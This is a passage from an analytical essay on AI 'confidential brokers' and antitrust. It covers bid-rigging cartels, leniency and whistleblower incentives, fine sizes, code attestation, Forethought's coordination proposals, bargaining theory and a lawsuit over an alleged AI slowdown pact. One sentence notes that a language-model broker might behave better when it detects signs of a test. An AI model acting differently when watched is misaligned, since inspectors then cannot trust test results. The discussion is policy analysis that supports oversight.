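q × 3,000,000 > (1 − q) × 400,000

which means when q is above about 12%. If the three contractors have met and taken notes, Arden might think there is a 20% chance that one of the others will talk, so it should confess first. If all three deal only with the broker and can prove little about each other, Arden might put the chance at 5% and stay silent. These figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

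Arden's confession would also be less useful if Arden could not name the other members, but its cooperation could still help investigators a great deal. They could watch Arden's account before the next few auctions. If the broker told Arden each time what to bid in order to lose, and the sealed bids then matched its predictions, chance would soon become an implausible explanation. The investigators would know which firms had won and could search their offices.

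The operator could reveal far more than any client, but the US leniency programme excludes a company that clearly led or originated the cartel. That would probably rule out an operator that recruited the members. Making an exception for operators would let some organisers escape punishment, but it might still be worthwhile because one operator's confession could expose many cartels.

Rewards give the operator's staff a separate reason to talk. An engineer who wrote the broker's instructions may be the only person who understands the whole scheme. Since July 2025 the US Justice Department has offered whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the criminal fine in antitrust cases where the fine is at least $1 million. Not every cartel qualifies, because the offence must have affected the US Postal Service, which runs the programme with the department. The first payment, of $1 million, was made in January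 2026. Britain pays at most £250,000, which may be too little to persuade an engineer who expects never to work in the industry again.

### Inspecting the broker's program

The right to inspect RealPage's code has a weakness, because a company could show inspectors one program and run another. With an attested broker, inspectors could record the fingerprint of the program they examined. They or the clients could later check that the same program was still running, without reading anyone's session. For this check to work, the fingerprint would also have to cover the broker's instructions.

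Reading the code would reveal little about how a language model behaves. Inspectors would have to test it on many variations of the three contractors' case, since a model might pass one test and fail a slightly different one, or behave better if it detected signs of a test.

Inspectors will not test a broker that contractors run in secret, but public buyers can ask bidders about their software. Companies bidding for US federal contracts generally have to certify that they set their prices independently. A county could also require bidders to name any broker they used and to confirm that the broker did not use a rival's confidential data. Arden could lie, but prosecutors might find it easier to prove a false statement than an agreement to rig bids.

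*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) considers how penalties, leniency, audits and similar tools could apply to groups of AI agents. It notes that penalising a particular agent may achieve little because people can easily copy or modify it. Likewise, if an authority shut down a broker, its operator could change a line of code and relaunch it with a new fingerprint. Authorities therefore have to penalise the people and companies behind the broker.

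### How large would the fines have to be?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence also applies to fines, so a fine deters a cartel only if it is at least the cartel's gain divided by the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 15% | $67 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 5% | $200 million |

A broker that reduced the chance of detection from 15% to 5% would thus triple the fine needed to deter the same cartel.

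Nobody knows the real chance of catching a cartel, because undetected cartels do not appear in the data. The best-known estimate, by Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard in 1991, is that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in any given year. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts six years has a 62% chance of getting caught, so the fine would have to be $16 million to cancel, on average, a total gain of $10 million. At 5% a year, the chance over six years is 26% and the fine would have to be $38 million.

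Fines also have legal limits. In the United States, the maximum for a company is $100 million or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is larger. For a cartel that gained $10 million and cost its customers about the same, the limit is $100 million. That is enough to deter the cartel when the chance of detection is 15%, but only half of what is needed at 5%. Customers can also sue for triple damages, which might add $30 million. The EU limits a fine to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a contractor with sales of $50 million a year could pay at most $5 million.

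Even without these limits, a small contractor could not pay $200 million. Authorities would therefore gain more from raising the chance of detection, since doubling it from 5% to 10% halves the fine needed to deter a cartel. Prison can deter the managers of a firm that has no money to lose, but prosecutors would first have to prove that a particular manager knowingly joined the cartel.

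## Are confidential brokers worth building despite the risk?

Forethought, the research organisation that warned about price-setting, still wants people to build some confidential brokers. It might be better to build none if authorities can catch only some of the cartels that use them.

### Forethought's case

In 2026 Forethought described six ways AI could soon help people coordinate. Two overlap with a confidential broker. In automated negotiation, AI delegates bargain for their clients through a neutral mediator that can receive secrets without disclosing them. In confidential monitoring, an AI auditor inspects one party's records, reports on questions both parties chose, and keeps no copy of the data.

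The case for building confidential brokers starts with good deals that nobody makes today because the parties would have to reveal too much or couldn't check that the other side had kept its word. For example, a clothing company might pay extra for cotton grown without forced labour, but its supplier won't name the farms because the company could then buy from them directly. An AI auditor could check the farms' records and report only whether the cotton qualifies.

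Forethought also hopes for much larger benefits, such as fewer wars and governments that citizens can hold to account. It thinks AI developers under competitive pressure will tend to race ahead, and better coordination may be close to necessary for developing very powerful AI safely.

The same authors warn that these tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings and stage coups, and could help AI companies collude against everyone else. They still favour building some versions, because they expect very large benefits and think somebody will almost certainly build the technology anyway. Careful people who start early could influence which versions spread.

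Forethought wants what it calls "defence-favoured" coordination technology, meaning projects that anticipate misuse and choose their designs accordingly, rather than faster progress on every kind of coordination tool. The term doesn't provide a test for whether a particular broker qualifies. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which versions are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. It also hasn't settled how private data should be, since surveillance is a risk when data is widely available and collusion is easier when data is completely private.

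Its examples of tools with little potential for misuse are open group discussions led by AI and widely available software that finds weaknesses in an organisation's rules. Neither depends on secrecy, so someone could accept Forethought's general argument and still oppose confidential brokers.

The claim that somebody will build confidential brokers anyway is only a partial defence of building them. A cartel could copy a careful project's code and remove the checks. But capable models and trusted execution environments (TEEs) are already available to rent, so copying the code might not save the cartel much work.

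### Who would benefit first?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. If three contractors rig the county's road contract and split the $600,000 gain equally, each makes $200,000. If the county has 100,000 taxpayers, the rigging costs each of them $6, which is hardly worth the effort of complaining.

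Forethought expects firms to have clear commercial reasons to adopt negotiation tools, and governments and the wider public to move more slowly. Confidential monitoring may need public or charitable funding, because it is expensive to develop and its benefits are widely shared. Contractors could therefore have brokers well before the county has anything comparable.

The reply is that buyers and sellers face different obstacles to coordinating. Three contractors who want to rig a bid can easily meet, but they fear getting caught. Buyers have nothing to hide, but organising them takes time and money, and AI could reduce both. Forethought has sketched an AI facilitator that would interview the members of a group of up to 300 people separately, then propose a plan.

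A county that awards four road contracts a year would struggle to spot on its own that firms were rigging bids by taking turns winning. Twenty counties could look for this pattern together through a confidential broker. Each would submit the bids it had received and its engineers' cost estimates, which it keeps secret so that bidders can't aim just below them. The broker would report which firms seemed to be taking turns, without showing any county's estimates to the others.

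Whistleblowers could use a similar service. Callisto, an American non-profit, lets survivors of sexual assault record who attacked them and matches those who name the same person. A cartel version could hold a statement from one of Brook's engineers until somebody at another firm described the same scheme. In the earlier example, confessing became Arden's better choice once it thought the chance of someone else exposing the ring was above about 12%. A trusted service might push Arden's estimate above that level. It would not help with unwitting coordination, because the engineer would have nothing to report.

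These uses are plausible, but colluding bidders may still start using brokers before public buyers do. A county needs a budget and perhaps legal authority before it can pool its data, whereas three contractors only need to agree among themselves. A funder who accepts Forethought's argument should therefore probably pay for the buyers' tools first.

### How many good deals could a broker unlock?

The benefits of confidential brokers are limited. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private price limits will sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both, whatever procedure they use, including a broker. This holds when the two limits are independent, their possible ranges overlap, both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and nobody subsidises the trade.

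Suppose Arden's maximum price for crushed stone (v) and the quarry's minimum (c) could each be anything between $16 and $24 a tonne, with every value equally likely. The broker asks for both limits and, if they overlap, sets the price halfway between them. Both sides have a reason to exaggerate. In the standard solution, they report

Arden's reported maximum = ⅔v + 6

quarry's reported minimum = ⅔c + 7.33

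If Arden's true maximum is $24 and the quarry's true minimum is $20, Arden reports $22, the quarry reports $20.67, and they trade at $21.33. If Arden's maximum is only $21, it reports $20. That is below the quarry's $20.67, so the broker finds no overlap and the deal fails, even though $20.50 would have suited both.

In this example, the two sides trade only when their combined gain is at least $2 a tonne. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the broker achieves 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure can do better in this case.

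The broker could get honest answers by charging Arden the quarry's reported minimum and paying the quarry Arden's reported maximum. Neither side could then improve its own price by lying. But Arden would pay $20, the quarry would receive $24, and the broker would lose $4 on every tonne.

The parties exaggerate to affect the price, not because they fear a leak, so even perfect secrecy doesn't solve this problem. A broker could still help by inspecting accounts that the quarry would never show a customer, which leaves less room to exaggerate. It can also add terms that make the whole deal more valuable, such as night deliveries. Competition among several buyers and sellers also reduces the loss, as does a reputation for honesty among firms that deal with each other often.

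A cartel can sometimes escape the limit altogether if its members can pay one another. Preston McAfee and John McMillan showed in 1992 that such payments let a bidding ring reliably give the job to the member with the lowest costs. In their model, a ring that can't make payments generally does no better than choosing the winner at random, although in practice favours on later contracts can partly replace money. A broker that refuses to move money between competitors would therefore make rings less profitable, and it would give up few honest deals.

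### The operator's power

Another objection is that whoever runs a widely used broker gains power over its clients. Arden and the quarry would both accept any price from $20 to $24, and the broker decides where in that range its proposal falls. An operator that raised prices by 25 cents a tonne would move $2.5 million from buyers to quarries on sales of 10 million tonnes, and any single buyer would be unlikely to notice. Attestation would show that both sides were using the approved program, but not that the model inside it was fair. Competing operators that all licensed the same model would probably share its biases.

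An operator could run a sample of cases through several models from different developers and investigate any disagreements. It could also publish the average split of gains between buyers and sellers. Those averages would show a general tilt towards quarries but could easily miss occasional favours to one client, so the operator should not own or invest in firms that use its broker.

### A pact to slow AI development

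Forethought hopes that better coordination will let AI developers choose caution, but an agreement to be cautious can also restrict competition. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models.

The alleged agreement was mostly public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide coordination to limit the rate of AI progress. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarises the complaint's account of the responses. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to the plan's first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the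 right path forward. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for a stream of improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if the companies agree to slow those improvements. They concede in the complaint that this effect has not yet shown up in any product, and they don't claim that prices rose. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption from antitrust law.

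Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint cites Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence of intent. The first inference is weak, because a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask for permission.

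The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Levine reports that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four, but none had answered in court. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. At the time of that report, no court had certified a class or tested the allegations.

A court may have to decide whether the public replies were promises or only opinions. Altman's alleged commitment to a first step sounds more like a promise than Musk's three words do. If there was an agreement, the companies' safety concerns might not make it legal. According to an analysis in Lawfare, antitrust law could condemn a detailed agreement among rivals about when to release products, possibly without considering the reasons for it. Clear rules on when a pause starts and ends make the pause more credible, but also make it look more like a cartel's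 limit on output.

### What should a cautious broker have done?

The reported allegations don't involve a confidential broker, but one would be an obvious tool for such a pact. Each company would want proof that the others had slowed down without having to show them its own research. Forethought's confidential auditor could provide that proof, serving AI companies the way AC-Treuhand's annual audits served the tin producers.

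Suppose the four companies had asked a broker to set a common pace. They are competitors, and the proposal would limit how quickly their products improve, so it would fail the checks for unlawful agreements. The companies could object that their case differs from Arden and Brook dividing up the county, because Arden can save on travel by leaving the coast whether or not Brook does the same, but one cautious AI company can't prevent harm from a rival's model. This is a serious argument for coordination, but a broker has no authority to accept it on the public's behalf.

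Without government clearance, the broker should therefore have declined to set a pace, release dates or limits on computing power. It should also have refused to tell any company whether the others would slow down if that company did, because that would pass assurances between competitors.

It could still have helped with narrower tasks, such as comparing safety tests or circulating reports of dangerous behaviour with release plans removed. It could also have drafted a joint request to Congress, since US antitrust law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For any of this work, the broker should have suggested a lawyer's review and asked to keep a record. Companies that have announced their aims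 publicly have less reason to want the session deleted.

### What government clearance would change

The effect of a clearance would depend on who gave it. A business review letter would state only the Justice Department's own intentions, so subscribers could still sue. An agency waiver would not prevent those suits either, unless a statute gave it wider effect.

Congress can go further by passing an antitrust exemption for AI safety. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under certain voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises. A similar law could define which topics companies may discuss and when the permission expires. A broker could help enforce those limits, since officials could use attestation to check that it was running a program restricted to the approved questions. But it would probably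 have to keep records for officials instead of deleting everything. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission.

A cleared slowdown would still harm subscribers, but public officials, rather than the companies, would have decided that the extra safety was worth that harm.

The companies may not get an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes holding safety talks without an exemption.

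### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of confidential brokers disagree partly about what currently stops cartels. If most would-be cartels already have a safe way to communicate and fail because members cheat or new firms enter, brokers will lead to few new cartels. If many small groups of firms would collude but are afraid to discuss it, cheap brokers could lead to many more. Cases with human go-betweens can't settle this, because they involve cartels that found one.

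They also disagree about how many honest deals fail for lack of confidentiality. Yang and Nyarko's experiment is only weak evidence because its stakes were so small. A trial in which firms negotiated real supply contracts with and without a broker would be much better evidence.

The effect of safeguards is just as uncertain. Supporters expect a careful broker to turn cartels away and set a standard for others, while opponents expect the cartels to move to a broker without checks. Researchers could measure how often a broker's checks fail, but it would be harder to find out where the rejected clients went.

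Early sales might show who benefits first. If contractors buy brokers years before counties do, the opponents will have been right about the timing, even if counties eventually catch up.
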